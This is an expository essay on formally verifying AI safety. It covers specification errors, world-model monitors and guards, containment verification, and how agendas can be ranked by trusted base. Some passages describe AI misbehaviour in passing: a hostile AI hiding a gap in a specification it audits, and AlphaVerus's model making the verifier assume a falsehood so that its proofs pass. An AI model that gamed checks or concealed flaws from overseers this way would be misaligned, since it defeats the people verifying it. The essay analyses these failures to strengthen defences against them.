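One of Hurley's participants had a promising method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then check whether the rules would stop it. Anyone checking a specification for a possibly hostile AI should read it this way. Both research teams suggest that people who look for loopholes at work, such as lawyers and auditors, might outperform logicians, but neither has tested this.

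### When an AI proves the wrong statement

AI systems now attempt thousands of formal mathematical statements, which offers a way to see how often experts write statements that don't match what they mean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of more than 7,500 Lean statements, many of them open problems, that Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors.

One of them was problem 124 from the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system called Aristotle proved it in 2025, but accounts differ on what it proved. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement had contained an unintended extra condition, but the proof didn't use it. The kernel's check of the proof doesn't help settle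 this disagreement, which is about what Erdős meant. Other errors were simpler, such as writing *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0 in problem 480.

After releasing a test set of 100 statements from the collection, the project audited it and found at least 14 that didn't match their sources:

- Seven differed slightly in meaning but were no easier to prove.
- Four were impossible to prove as written.
- Three were weaker than intended.

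In a safety project, the three weak statements would be the worst, because the proof succeeds when a specification is too weak, and nobody has a reason to look for the error. When a specification is impossible to satisfy, the proof fails and somebody investigates.

Specifications written by machines have the same problem, which Bursuc and colleagues also found in their benchmark. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that two language models together produced specifications and proof hints that solved 98.2% of 110 Dafny tasks. Along the way, some programs passed verification against specifications that were too weak, and test cases exposed these specifications. For example, a test might assert that sorting 3, 1 gives 1, 3. Dafny checks this assertion using only the sorting program's specification, not its code. If the specification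 requires only that the output be in ascending order, the assertion doesn't follow and the check fails.

The evidence is thinner outside programming and mathematics. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed specifications that language models had drafted from food-safety law, and 64 of their 105 comments pointed out possible problems. The share of faulty specifications may be higher or lower. Corrections can also introduce errors. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an expert examined 30 edits to a software specification and found that five added incorrect claims.

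### Which specification errors can tools catch?

*Formal Conjectures* sorts faulty statements by the source of the fault, which also helps show what tools can do about each kind. In a translation error, the informal text is clear but the formal version doesn't match it. In an underspecified problem, the text omits something its readers were expected to know. In a source error, the text itself differs from what its author intended.

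Tools are already good at finding translation errors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the statements of 50 recent theorems in Lean by hand. Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed every statement in depth. The team then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for discrepancies, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50, so expert review had missed errors in at least 22% of the statements. Nobody has found another mistake since the release, although outsiders had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the theorems by October.

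The models also found seven published papers that omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. One theorem gives a positive quantity an upper limit that includes a factor of log ℓ. That limit is 0 when ℓ = 1, so the paper should have required ℓ to be at least 2. Any mathematician can see this once someone points it out, but the authors, the journal's referees and the team's own reviewers had apparently missed some of these gaps.

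An AI can also test a statement by trying to prove and disprove it. A surprisingly easy success usually means the statement is misstated, and the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run DeepMind's AlphaProof to check for this. Other tools help people check a formula by displaying example behaviours that satisfy it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which turns a standard for automated driving into formulas, describes one such program. The paper's authors found the program useful even though they had backgrounds in logic.

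It also helps to settle the statement before anyone tries to prove it. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (December 2025) called for "challenge files", in which a trusted person states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. A program can then confirm that a submitted proof proves that exact statement. The *Formal Conjectures* collection has served this purpose for several famous results, including the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A challenge file prevents an AI from quietly changing the statement, but the original statement may itself be wrong.

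For the other two kinds of error, a tool can reveal a question that only people can answer. In January 2026, Aristotle produced a proof for Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the published problem was vague at the time and nobody was sure what Erdős had intended. Erdős died in 1996, so mathematicians had to judge what would count as a solution. They considered the problem solved after a second formal proof followed two days later. The people who specify an AI's limits will be available to answer questions, but they may not have thought about the particular case, or may disagree about it.

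AI audits also work best when the auditing AI is honest. A hostile system that audited a specification it had written could leave a gap and fail to report it. Using a different model for the audit makes this less likely, provided the two models don't share blind spots or cooperate.

### Can the important properties be specified at all?

Critics of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan think it fails before there is a specification to misread, because nobody knows how to write the specifications that matter. For example, to prove that an AI obeys a rule to refuse to help terrorists spread harmful viruses, someone would have to define "help", "terrorist" and "virus" in terms of the program's inputs and outputs.

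Even "dog" seems too hard to define formally. A colour photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of 3,145,728 numbers, and no one can write a readable formula that determines from those numbers whether the photograph shows a dog. The best available definition is a trained neural network, so a proof that an AI's concept of a dog agrees with this definition would still require people to trust that network.

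Defenders of the plan accept that people will have to trust some networks, and see proof as a way to choose them more carefully. Their main reply is that coarse rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Programmers can already specify that a program must never read outside its own memory, run forever or reveal private information. Similar rules could forbid robots and cars from crashing into things. Trusted simulations of physical systems would help people develop finer rules later.

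Some of these examples are easier to specify than others. Memory safety requires no judgement about the outside world. A rule about private information is easy to state only once someone has labelled the private data, and those labels become part of the trusted base. Defenders also offer "Don't harm humans" as an example, but it brings back the original difficulty. Whether coarse rules are enough also depends on how an AI might do damage. For example, an AI that persuaded an official to release a pathogen might not break any of them.

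A related dispute is about how much a world model must cover. Sceptics say that conventional tools can already check simple things, such as whether a program leaks secrets or a bridge will stand. They argue that checking much more would require a world model that predicts the world about as well as the AI does. Defenders answer that a world model can cover a narrow subject in detail. Such a model of the human body might show that a chemical is dangerous to swallow, even if the AI that proposed the chemical knows many things the model leaves out.

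The defenders seem right that a useful model needn't match the AI in every subject. But nobody has a good enough model of the body, and such a model would be far harder to audit than the tank model. The critics' argument is stronger against a single specification for all of an AI's conduct than against separate limits on particular machines.

### Checking a world model while it is in use

An engineer can read the tank model's few assumptions in a minute, but can't read a learned model's assumptions this way because its predictions depend on learned numbers. A line count doesn't include those numbers.

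Auditors can't check some models in advance because the system builds them while it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, give the example of a self-driving car, which uses cameras and other sensors to build its model of the road and other traffic during the journey. Auditors can still examine the software that builds the model.

An alternative is to check during operation whether the world is behaving as the model allows, as the monitor in Safeguarded AI does. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, uses proof to derive such checks from a verified model. If the sensor readings pass the check, the model permits them and the safety theorem still applies. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over.

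A simple version for the acid tank shows what these checks can do. Suppose the model adds that an open valve lets in between 4 and 5 litres a minute and that no acid leaves. Let *g*₀ be the gauge reading at the start and *g*ₙ the reading after *n* minutes with the valve open. Each reading may be wrong by up to 4 litres, so the difference between them may be wrong by up to 8. If the model is right, then

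4*n* − 8 ≤ *g*ₙ − *g*₀ ≤ 5*n* + 8

Suppose the gauge sticks at 80, so that *g*ₙ − *g*₀ is always 0. After three minutes, the left-hand side is 4, the condition fails, and the monitor shuts the valve. The tank held at most 84 litres at the start and has gained at most 15, so it holds no more than 99. But if the gauge sticks at 90, the tank may already hold 94 litres and could overflow in the second minute, before the monitor detects the fault.

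The proof that the tank never overflows does not use the minimum inflow of 4 litres. But without that assumption, a reading that never changes would be consistent with the model, and the monitor would never detect the stuck gauge. Adding the assumption therefore makes the model easier to check, even though it lengthens the list of assumptions.

Such monitors work only if errors show up before they do harm. That is realistic for a tank, whose level changes gradually, but much less so for a model that predicts which DNA sequences cause disease, because the first clear sign of an error might be an outbreak.

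Bloomfield and Rushby apply similar reasoning to guards, the programs that block an AI's unsafe actions. Engineers can build a guard by conventional methods and establish with high confidence that it works as designed. But the guard checks whether an action is safe by simulating it in a model. If a self-driving car's perception system has missed a cyclist, a guard that works as designed but uses the same model will approve driving into the cyclist.

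The first proposed remedy is to give the guard a simpler model of its own. Automatic emergency braking, for example, needs only a radar and a model of how vehicles move. Engineers can provide strong assurance for it under narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. However, it brakes harshly, sometimes without need, which may cause a rear-end collision, and it does nothing about other dangers.

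Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a middle layer. For example, a car's main system might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. A second system with a different learned model might detect only an unknown obstruction and change lanes early, so the car doesn't need the emergency brake. This middle system only has to reduce how often the car needs the brake, so nobody has to prove that it keeps the car safe.

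In the longer run, they would like the main model to predict the next sensor readings. A large gap between the predictions and the readings would signal that the model has gone wrong, much as the condition on the gauge does. This could let people check a learned model even if they can't read it. They are less hopeful about general-purpose systems such as language models, partly because nobody knows in advance where people will use these systems, so nobody can list the hazards.

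### What do readers think has been proved?

Readers may believe that a proof covers more than it does, even if the proof is valid, its specification adequate and its world model accurate. In a 2018 paper on the fine print of formal proofs, Toby Murray and Paul van Oorschot examined what users get from a proof about software. The proof's assumptions restrict how users may deploy the software, and developers may have altered it to make the proof possible. A user who hears only that a product is "formally verified" learns about neither. For example, someone who runs seL4 with a network card that has unrestricted access to memory breaks an assumption of its proof, but can still truthfully say that the kernel is verified.

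Headlines about mathematical results can also lead readers to conclude more than was proved. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem shows that the equations can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This establishes two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem. The theorem does not show that the same breakdown can happen without an outside force.

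The way software displays a theorem can mislead too. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, Adams (2016) gave a variable a name that looks like part of a logical formula, so HOL Light displayed a theorem that seems to mean that some number equals every number. The kernel had correctly accepted a theorem that means only that some number equals the number the variable stands for.

Adams proposed that independent experts audit important proofs and assume that the team behind them may have been careless or dishonest. The auditor first reruns the project and finds the final theorem, then exports the proof steps to a more trustworthy program, which checks them again. The auditor can then ignore the original proof scripts and examine only the axioms, the display settings, the theorem and the definitions it uses.

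Adams audited part of Flyspeck, a project that Thomas Hales started in 2003 to formalise a proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. The audited part has roughly 450,000 lines of proof scripts, and exporting it took about seven hours. Two other programs accepted the proof, and one of them confirmed that the scripts had added no axioms. Adams had helped with Flyspeck, so didn't count this as an independent audit.

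The audited theorem proves the Kepler conjecture only if a classification of certain graphs and two large sets of inequalities are correct. Other parts of Flyspeck prove those, in about 600 separate sessions and with a second proof assistant. A reader who sees only one session could mistake a conditional result for the whole proof, or overlook an inconsistency between sessions.

The auditor must also compare the formal statement with Kepler's claim. Flyspeck represents spheres of radius 1 by their centres and defines a packing as a set of centres at least 2 apart. The formal statement says that, for every packing, there is a constant *c* such that, for all *r* ≥ 1,

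number of centres within *r* of the origin ≤ π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

Multiplying both sides by the volume of one sphere, 4π/3, and dividing by the volume of the large ball, 4π*r*³/3, gives the share of space that the spheres fill. The right-hand side becomes π/√18 + *c*/*r*, which approaches π/√18, or about 0.74, as *r* grows, so the formula does express Kepler's claim.

Suppose someone had typed 3 instead of 2 in the definition of a packing. The spheres would then be too far apart to touch. The theorem would still be true, but a few lines about volumes would prove it. A proof checker would accept that proof, so an auditor would have to notice that 3 is the wrong number.

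Many people know what number should appear in the Kepler conjecture. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow pointed out that an ordinary referee would find it much harder to confirm that a Lean theorem matches an obscure lemma in a new paper, even when the author is honest and helpful. Chow suggested starting with famous open problems instead. A specification for an AI system resembles the obscure lemma in that it will usually be new and few people will have studied it.

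## Can agendas be ranked by trusted base when they prove different things?

Specifications are hard to judge, so it would be convenient to compare agendas without judging their specifications. Trusted base size seems to allow this, because a kernel or compiler has the same number of lines whatever theorem it serves. Such a ranking would be specification-neutral, meaning it wouldn't depend on which specification each agenda proves. In practice, this could mean ranking agendas without considering what each one proves, without considering whether that was the right thing to prove, or by counting only components that would serve any proof.

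### What could a neutral ranking compare?

A ranking by trusted base that ignores what is proved might compare 3,000 trusted lines behind a proof about reading files with 15,000 behind a proof about a power grid. *Containment Verification* has a scale that also ignores what is proved, but it ranks guarantees by strength rather than trusted base. On this scale, a guarantee is empirical if it covers only tested inputs, distributional if it covers an assumed distribution of inputs, and universal if it covers every action the AI could choose. Moon and Varshney classify their own method as universal and training on human feedback as at best distributional.

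The scale makes sense for comparing two guarantees of the same property. It can mislead when the properties differ, because a universal guarantee that an agent reads only one folder may matter less than a fairly reliable guarantee that the agent doesn't deceive people. What "every action" covers also depends on which actions the interface allows. A universal guarantee is easy to get if the only possible action is to do nothing.

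Ranking agendas without regard to adequacy means taking each specification as given and judging only whether the proof can be trusted. Philipp makes a similar distinction for the verification farm, whose rules stop agents from changing a specification after review but can't guarantee that it was correct to begin with. Setting adequacy aside is reasonable when choosing between proof tools, but it biases a ranking of agendas because they rely on their specifications to different degrees. A containment policy may consist of a folder, a list of tools and a step limit, while a comprehensive rule against harm could fill a book or depend on neural networks. Leaving out both specifications would remove a small item from the first trusted base and perhaps the largest item from the second.

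The remaining option is to compare only general-purpose components. For example, *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), a machine-checked proof about the smallest possible sorting networks, has a table that marks each component as trusted or untrusted. The formal problem statement is the only trusted component specific to the project, so the other trusted components could be compared with those behind any other proof.

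AI agendas have many more special-purpose components, such as gauges, threat models and definitions of harm. Some components are also hard to classify as special-purpose or general-purpose. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports a classification of trusted components that gives formal models of system parts, such as a processor, their own category. Such models can be of either kind, since a processor model serves every program that runs on the processor, while a model of an acid tank serves only that tank. General-purpose components can still be ranked, but the ranking mostly compares tools that the agendas could borrow from one another.

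### A proof of nothing needs no trust

The main objection to comparing trusted bases across specifications is that, by the Orange Book's definition, a base exists only relative to a security policy. The 1991 US guidance on trusted databases, part of *The Rainbow Books*, applied the same idea to parts of a base. Each part controls the access of a set of subjects *S* to a set of objects *O* under a stated policy *P*, and which components belong to the part depends on *P*.

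A policy that rules nothing out has an empty trusted base. Suppose the payment firm proves only that *s* ≤ *L* or *s* > *L*. This is true whatever the compiler, the bank or a thief does, so the guarantee needs no assumptions. Ranking by size would therefore place this proof above every serious agenda.

This is obviously not a safety guarantee, but serious proposals can have less obvious versions of the same problem. For example, a firm that drops its rule about approved suppliers gets a smaller trusted base but a worse guarantee.

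The system itself can also be trivial. If the payment program refuses every request, it is useless, but the guarantee is still valid because *s* stays at 0 and never exceeds the limit. The proof involves no addition, so overflow can't invalidate it, and the bank has no payments to repeat.

Philipp describes a subtler case, in which one of the farm's certificate checkers secretly rejects some valid certificates. It would still satisfy the main theorem about the checkers, which is that they accept only valid certificates. One remedy is to also prove that the checker accepts every valid certificate. Similarly, the firm could require its program to pay every legitimate request that fits within the limit, which would bring the arithmetic back into the trusted base.

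### An ordering by inclusion and implication

A fair comparison has to consider the proved property and the trusted base together. Engineers compare components of cars and aircraft in a similar way. In *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) describe a component by a contract: a set of assumptions about its surroundings and promises that hold under those assumptions. One contract dominates another if its assumptions are weaker and its promises stronger.

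The same idea gives an ordering of AI safety agendas, although this application has no known published source. Let agenda X have trusted base *B* and guarantee property *P*, and let agenda Y have trusted base *B*′ and guarantee property *P*′. X is at least as good as Y if

*B* ⊆ *B*′ and *P* → *P*′

In words, X relies only on components that Y also relies on, and X's property implies Y's. If everything in *B*′ behaves as assumed, then everything in *B* does too, so *P* is true, and therefore *P*′ is true. Anyone who relies on Y can switch to X without losing the guarantee, however likely each component is to fail.

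X's property has to imply Y's by logic alone. If X's supporters need facts about the tank to derive Y's property from X's, they have to add those facts to X's base.

The ordering doesn't depend on whether Y's specification is adequate, because X also provides *P*′. But the properties have to cover what the system is meant to achieve as well as safety. Otherwise, the program that refuses every payment ranks above the useful one.

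This is only a partial order, meaning that some pairs have no winner. Suppose there are 10 possible assumptions, and each of two agendas needs each one with a probability of one half, independently. The chance that one base contains the other is then

2 × (3/4)¹⁰ − (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Suppose two agendas each include or omit 30 possible assumptions at random, with even odds for each. The chance that one agenda's assumptions are all among the other's is about 1 in 2,800. Real agendas have more in common than this, since nearly all of them run on ordinary computers. But for one agenda to rank above the other, the property it proves must also imply the other's.

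Rowe, Guttman and Liskov (2016), in *Measuring Protocol Strength with Security Goals*, came to a similar conclusion about security protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages safely. They consider system A at least as secure as system B if every attack that works against A also works against B. Often each system stops an attack that the other allows, so neither is at least as secure as the other. A single number, such as a line count, ranks even these pairs. They use lines of code as an example of an unreliable metric because it correlates only loosely with security.

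Stronger guarantees also tend to require more trust. In *Trust a Few*, Mittal and Thakkar (2026) study which assumptions a protocol needs for a given goal. They order sets of assumptions by inclusion and goals by implication. Assumptions that suffice for a strong goal also suffice for any weaker goal it implies, so the smallest sufficient set can't shrink as the goal gets stronger. If two agendas each rely on the smallest trusted base that supports their guarantees, the more ambitious one usually has the larger base, and the ordering doesn't rank either agenda above the other.

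### The same program with its solver trusted or checked

Verus accepts a Rust program if the solver z3 reports that the conditions in certain sets can't all hold at once. Suppose one agenda relies on z3's answers alone, while another verifies the same program but also uses a separate checker to confirm each answer from a certificate. Philipp did this for all 3,726 questions that arose in verifying 20 Rust packages. Both agendas prove the same property, so only their trusted bases differ.

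Checking z3's answers is worthwhile because researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in it. Philipp found another by asking z3 for a set *B* of numbers from 0 to 3 such that *B* contains 0 and the union of *B* with itself has four members. z3 reported that no such set exists, although {0, 1, 2, 3} is one. Verus never sends z3 queries about finite sets, so this bug doesn't affect it, but other bugs might.

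The agenda that checks the answers should clearly win, but the ordering as defined above gives no winner. Checking brings in a certificate checker, a parser, and the tools that verified and compiled them, none of which is in the other base. The problem is that a plain list doesn't show how its members work together. Let *c* be the statement that everything the two agendas share behaves as assumed, *z* that z3's answers are right, and *k* that the checker accepts only valid certificates. The guarantee that relies on z3 alone is

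*c* ∧ *z* → *P*

For the other agenda, as with the farm's pairs of checkers, it is enough that one of the two is right:

*c* ∧ (*z* ∨ *k*) → *P*

Whenever *z* is true, *z* ∨ *k* is also true, so the second guarantee assumes less. The ordering should therefore compare assumptions as statements instead of lists. X is at least as good as Y if Y's assumptions imply X's and X's property implies Y's. This ordering includes the case where one list contains another, and it ranks the agenda that checks the answers higher.

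Mittal and Thakkar show that protocols need the same kind of either/or assumption. In one of their examples, *B* sends *A* a number, and *A* proves that it is present by returning the number and both names, encrypted under one key and then under another. An attacker needs both keys to forge the reply. So it is enough to assume either that the number is new and the first key is secret, or that the number is new and the second key is secret. Neither set of assumptions contains the other, and the one assumption they share, that the number is new, is not enough. There is a single weakest assumption only if assumptions can include "at least one of the keys is secret".

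The comparison involving z3 has a small gap because Philipp had to modify z3 to make it write certificates. Strictly, the agenda that checks z3's answers ranks higher only if this change didn't make those answers less reliable. Checking also adds a modest amount of time, about as long as Verus's own verification of the same code.

### Containment verification and Guaranteed Safe AI

Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical plant that includes the acid tank. One team verifies the software around the agent, as in containment verification. Another follows *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and proves, relative to a world model, that the tank never overflows.

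| | Containment verification | Guaranteed Safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The agent reads files only in its folder, uses only approved tools and takes a limited number of steps | The tank never holds more than 100 litres |
| Trusted for this guarantee only | Dafny's verifier and compiler; the boundary policy; the assumption that every effect passes through the interface | The gauge and valve; the model of the tank; the verifier for the controller |
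| Harm the property allows | The agent uses an approved tool to overfill the tank | The agent reads a confidential personnel file |

Neither property implies the other and neither trusted base contains the other, so we can't rank one agenda above the other. Containment would probably have the smaller base by line count, but the plant's operators couldn't use that to decide whether to worry more about its files or its acid.

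Making the second specification more ambitious doesn't help. If the second team also proved the rules about files, tools and steps, its property would imply the first team's. But the second team would still have to trust the gauge, so its trusted base wouldn't be contained in the first team's.

The obvious solution is to use both methods. Surprisingly, the ordering as defined so far doesn't rank this above using only one. The combined property is stronger than either alone, but the combined base is larger. This treats the combination as a single guarantee that fails completely if any component fails. In fact, a stuck gauge would leave the file rules intact. It is more accurate to write

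(*B*₁ → *P*₁) ∧ (*B*₂ → *P*₂)

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ now stand for the statements that everything in each base behaves as assumed. Benveniste and colleagues combine contracts for the same component in this way, so that each promise depends only on its own assumptions. An agenda can then be a set of guarantees, and X is at least as good as Y if each of Y's guarantees has an equal or better counterpart among X's. By this definition, using both methods beats using either.

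This works only if the two methods don't interfere with each other. Suppose the containment software stops the agent at its step limit while the valve is open. The acid keeps flowing and the tank overflows, even though each team's proof was correct for the system it described. The tank model would have to include the step limit, or the software would have to shut the valve before stopping the agent.

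### Shrinking a trusted base on paper

Authors can make a trusted base look smaller without making anything safer. One way is to move an assumption into the premises of the theorem. Let *w* be the statement that the bank never repeats a payment, and let *b* cover the rest of the base. By elementary logic,

(*b* ∧ *w* → *P*) is equivalent to (*b* → (*w* → *P*))

The version on the right has a smaller base because the assumption about the bank has moved into the property, which now reads "if the bank never repeats a payment, at most $10,000 leaves the account". Ranking by size would therefore place this version higher, even though a repeated payment would do just as much damage. The ordering doesn't place it higher, because *w* → *P* doesn't imply *P*. A fair comparison would state each property as an outcome without conditions and put all its premises in the base.

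Containment verification assumes that every effect passes through the interface, which is a large premise of this kind. The assumption takes up one line on a list of trusted items, but a single flaw in the operating system can break it. Moon and Varshney mention one such flaw, Copy Fail, which let ordinary programs gain extra privileges on Linux and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

In the extreme case, the premises contradict each other. Mittal and Thakkar give the example of assuming both that nobody ever sends a certain value and that it originates in exactly one place. No run of a protocol can satisfy both, so there is no run in which the assumptions hold and a goal fails. These two short assumptions therefore "prove" every goal. According to Philipp, the model in AlphaVerus, a system that generates verified programs, learned to exploit this by inserting a command that makes the verifier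 assume a falsehood.

Weakening the property can also shrink the base. In the protocol with two keys, the goal is that *A* has replied since *B* sent the number. If the goal is only that *A* replied to this number at some time, nobody has to assume that the number is new. But if *B* ever reuses a number, an attacker can replay an old reply, and the weaker goal is still met.

PKINIT, an extension of the Kerberos login system, is a similar case. Rowe and colleagues describe how an attacker with an account could pass off another user's request as its own, re-encrypt the server's reply for that user, and learn the key meant to protect the session. The flawed version still guaranteed that the server had recently been active, so a proof of that property would have been valid but would not have prevented the attack.

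The third way is to hide content in definitions. A specification can consist of the single line "the AI never takes an unsafe action", with "unsafe" defined as whatever a certain neural network classifies as unsafe. The line is easy to read, but its meaning depends on a network that is hard to read.

A short definition can determine whether an assumption prevents an attack. In a known attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, the attacker takes *B*'s reply to *A* and forwards it as their own message. Mittal and Thakkar show that assuming a confidential channel from *B* to *A* prevents this if "confidential" means that *B*'s messages never reach the attacker, but not if the attacker can redirect a message without reading it. The assumption is equally long either way, so counting lines or items wouldn't reveal the difference.

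A published ranking by size would encourage all three changes, because rewording a theorem takes far less work than verifying a compiler. Even among honest authors, it would favour those whose conventions give shorter lists.

Automatic checks of the lists would catch only some of this. The farm's tool for finding commands that skip proof missed two of the four that Philipp planted. One was in a type of file that the tool didn't scan, and the other was split across two lines. Philipp has fixed both gaps, but the tool was never meant to detect properties that are too weak or definitions that are misleading, so people would have to read the theorems to find those.

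### Where size still helps

Trusted base size works much better as a yardstick when the agendas share a specification. If two teams must prove the same statement with the same definitions, neither can gain by weakening the property. A team can still leave assumptions off its list, but the omissions are easier to spot when another team has proved the same thing.

If both teams count size in the same way, a trusted base can't be larger than one that contains it. So if X's base is larger than Y's, it isn't contained in Y's. But if X's base is smaller, it may still include something that Y's doesn't, so size alone can't show that one base is contained in another.

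Certificate checkers are a realistic example. The program cake_lpr and the farm's fast checker handle the same kind of certificate and have nearly the same specification, which is that if a certificate is accepted, the conditions can't all hold. The proof for cake_lpr extends to its machine code, while users of the farm's checker have to trust the Rust compiler. Philipp found the farm's checker about eight times as fast. The two also rely on different proof tools, so neither trusted base contains the other. Still, a user can see exactly what else they have to trust to get the extra speed.

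Listing a trusted base can also reveal mistakes in the list. Mittal and Thakkar turn this into a procedure:

1. Choose a set of assumptions and ask a protocol analyser for an attack that they don't stop.
2. Record which possible assumptions would have stopped the attack.
3. Find the smallest sets that stop every attack found so far, and test those in turn.

If none of the possible assumptions would stop an attack, the list is incomplete. The procedure can also find assumptions that aren't needed. Mittal and Thakkar applied it to 18 goals for ten protocols and their variants. In their model of the repaired PKINIT, the user could authenticate the server without one of the stated assumptions, though that assumption might still be needed for another goal, such as secrecy.

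Researchers could apply the method to AI agendas, but it would be harder than for protocols. The method needs a finite list of possible assumptions and a tool that finds attacks. No such tool exists for the model of a power grid, so people would have to search for attacks by hand and would probably miss some. Even for protocols, deciding whether a given number of assumptions is enough is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

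Size is also useful for ranking infrastructure that the agendas share. A compiler does the same job in every agenda, so two compilers can be compared against one specification. *The Rainbow Books* set out conditions for evaluating systems in layers. Each layer has its own policy, the argument for an upper layer may rely on the layers below meeting their specifications, and the dependencies must not be circular. Replacing a lower layer with one that does the same job and needs less trust improves everything built on it. At the chemical plant, a better-verified operating system would strengthen the guarantees about both the files and the tank, but it would not rank one above the other.

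## Would estimated failure probabilities rank agendas better than size?

A line count gives every trusted line the same weight, although some components are far more likely to fail than others. An alternative is to estimate each component's chance of failing and add up the estimates.

### Adding up the risks

If the property *P* is false, at least one member of the trusted base must have failed. The chance that *P* is false therefore can't exceed the chance that at least one member fails, which can't exceed the sum of the members' separate chances:

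Pr(¬*P*) ≤ Pr(¬*b*₁) + Pr(¬*b*₂) + … + Pr(¬*b*ₙ)

This holds whether or not the failures are independent. When two components tend to fail together, the sum counts those cases twice, so the real risk is lower than the sum. The risk is also lower if a component can fail without making *P* false.

Size is a fair stand-in for this sum only if the risk per line is similar across components. If component *i* has *L*ᵢ lines and a failure probability of *r*ᵢ per line, the sum is *r*₁*L*₁ + … + *r*ₙ*L*ₙ. When every *r*ᵢ equals *r*, this is *r* times the total number of lines, so both measures rank agendas in the same order. But the rates seem to differ a lot. In the verified distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, for example, a few hundred lines of connecting code contained most of the bugs.

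The following example uses invented numbers.

| | First agenda | Second agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted code | A 300-line checker | 15,000 lines |
| Chance that the code fails | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the world model fails | 0.2 | No world model |
| Upper bound on the chance that the guarantee fails | 0.2001 | 0.01 |

The first agenda is 50 times better by size, but the second is about 20 times better by the bound. The risk per line of code differs only by a factor of two, so the world model causes the reversal. Counting the model's text toward size would not correct the ranking. If the model had 500 lines, the first agenda would still have only 800 lines against the second's 15,000, although each line of the model would carry over a thousand times the risk of a line of the checker.

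The second agenda guarantees less, however. Suppose the first agenda's guarantee covers the chemical plant's acid tank and the second's covers only files. If the tank had a 30% chance of overflowing under the second agenda (also an invented number), operators worried about acid should choose the first, despite its higher bound. Neither agenda ranks above the other in the ordering by inclusion and implication, and adding up failure probabilities doesn't change that. The sum is a better measure than size of how far to trust a guarantee, but it leaves out how much the guarantee is worth.

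Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this kind of sum to part of a real argument that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the AI offline within seven days. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, the doubts about the argument's seven components may add up to at most 5%, so each component needs about 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and the seven components are only a fragment of a much larger case. When they assumed confidences of 60%, 80% and 90% in the three main claims, the doubts added up to more than 1, which made the bound useless.

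They also considered multiplying the confidences, which gave 20% for the same example but requires independence. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the sum too, but the sum doesn't need it.

They also observe, more importantly for comparing agendas, that each additional claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, so a more thorough argument tends to score worse. Counting stated assumptions has the same flaw. One remedy would be to give every agenda an extra entry for the chance that its list is incomplete. Only authors who had searched hard for hidden assumptions could justify a small number there.

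### Errors that accumulate over time

The number of lines in a trusted base doesn't depend on how long the system runs, but the risk does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple formula for this. Suppose an AI provably meets its specification for *n* steps according to a world model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The AI then meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

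(1 − ε)ⁿ

The reasoning is that the model must be right at every step, and that each step has a probability of at least 1 − ε of being right, given that the model has been right so far.

With ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the result is about 0.37, so a flawless proof combined with a model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step guarantees only a 37% chance of success. The tank's controller decides once a minute, so it would reach 1,000 steps in under 17 hours. To guarantee a 99% chance of success over a year, ε would have to be about two in 100 million.

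The formula gives a minimum probability of success, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the only possible error in the tank model is a forgotten pipe, and the chance of that is 0.001. If there is no such pipe in the first minute, there won't be one in the thousandth, so the probability of success stays at 99.9% however long the controller runs. Errors caused by changes in the world, such as a valve wearing out, are more likely to accumulate. Anyone using the formula has to know which kind of error to expect, and they can't learn that from the length of the model.

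### Do redundant checkers multiply small risks?

Adding failure probabilities is appropriate when every component has to work. But if a user runs two checkers, a false proof gets through only if both accept it. If each checker has a one in a thousand chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the failures aren't independent, that chance can be as high as one in a thousand, in which case the second checker adds no protection.

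*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of independence. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

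The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Some pairs were much worse than others. One program failed 323 times, and a program from the other university failed on all of those tests. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Running this pair together would have been no safer than running the better program alone.

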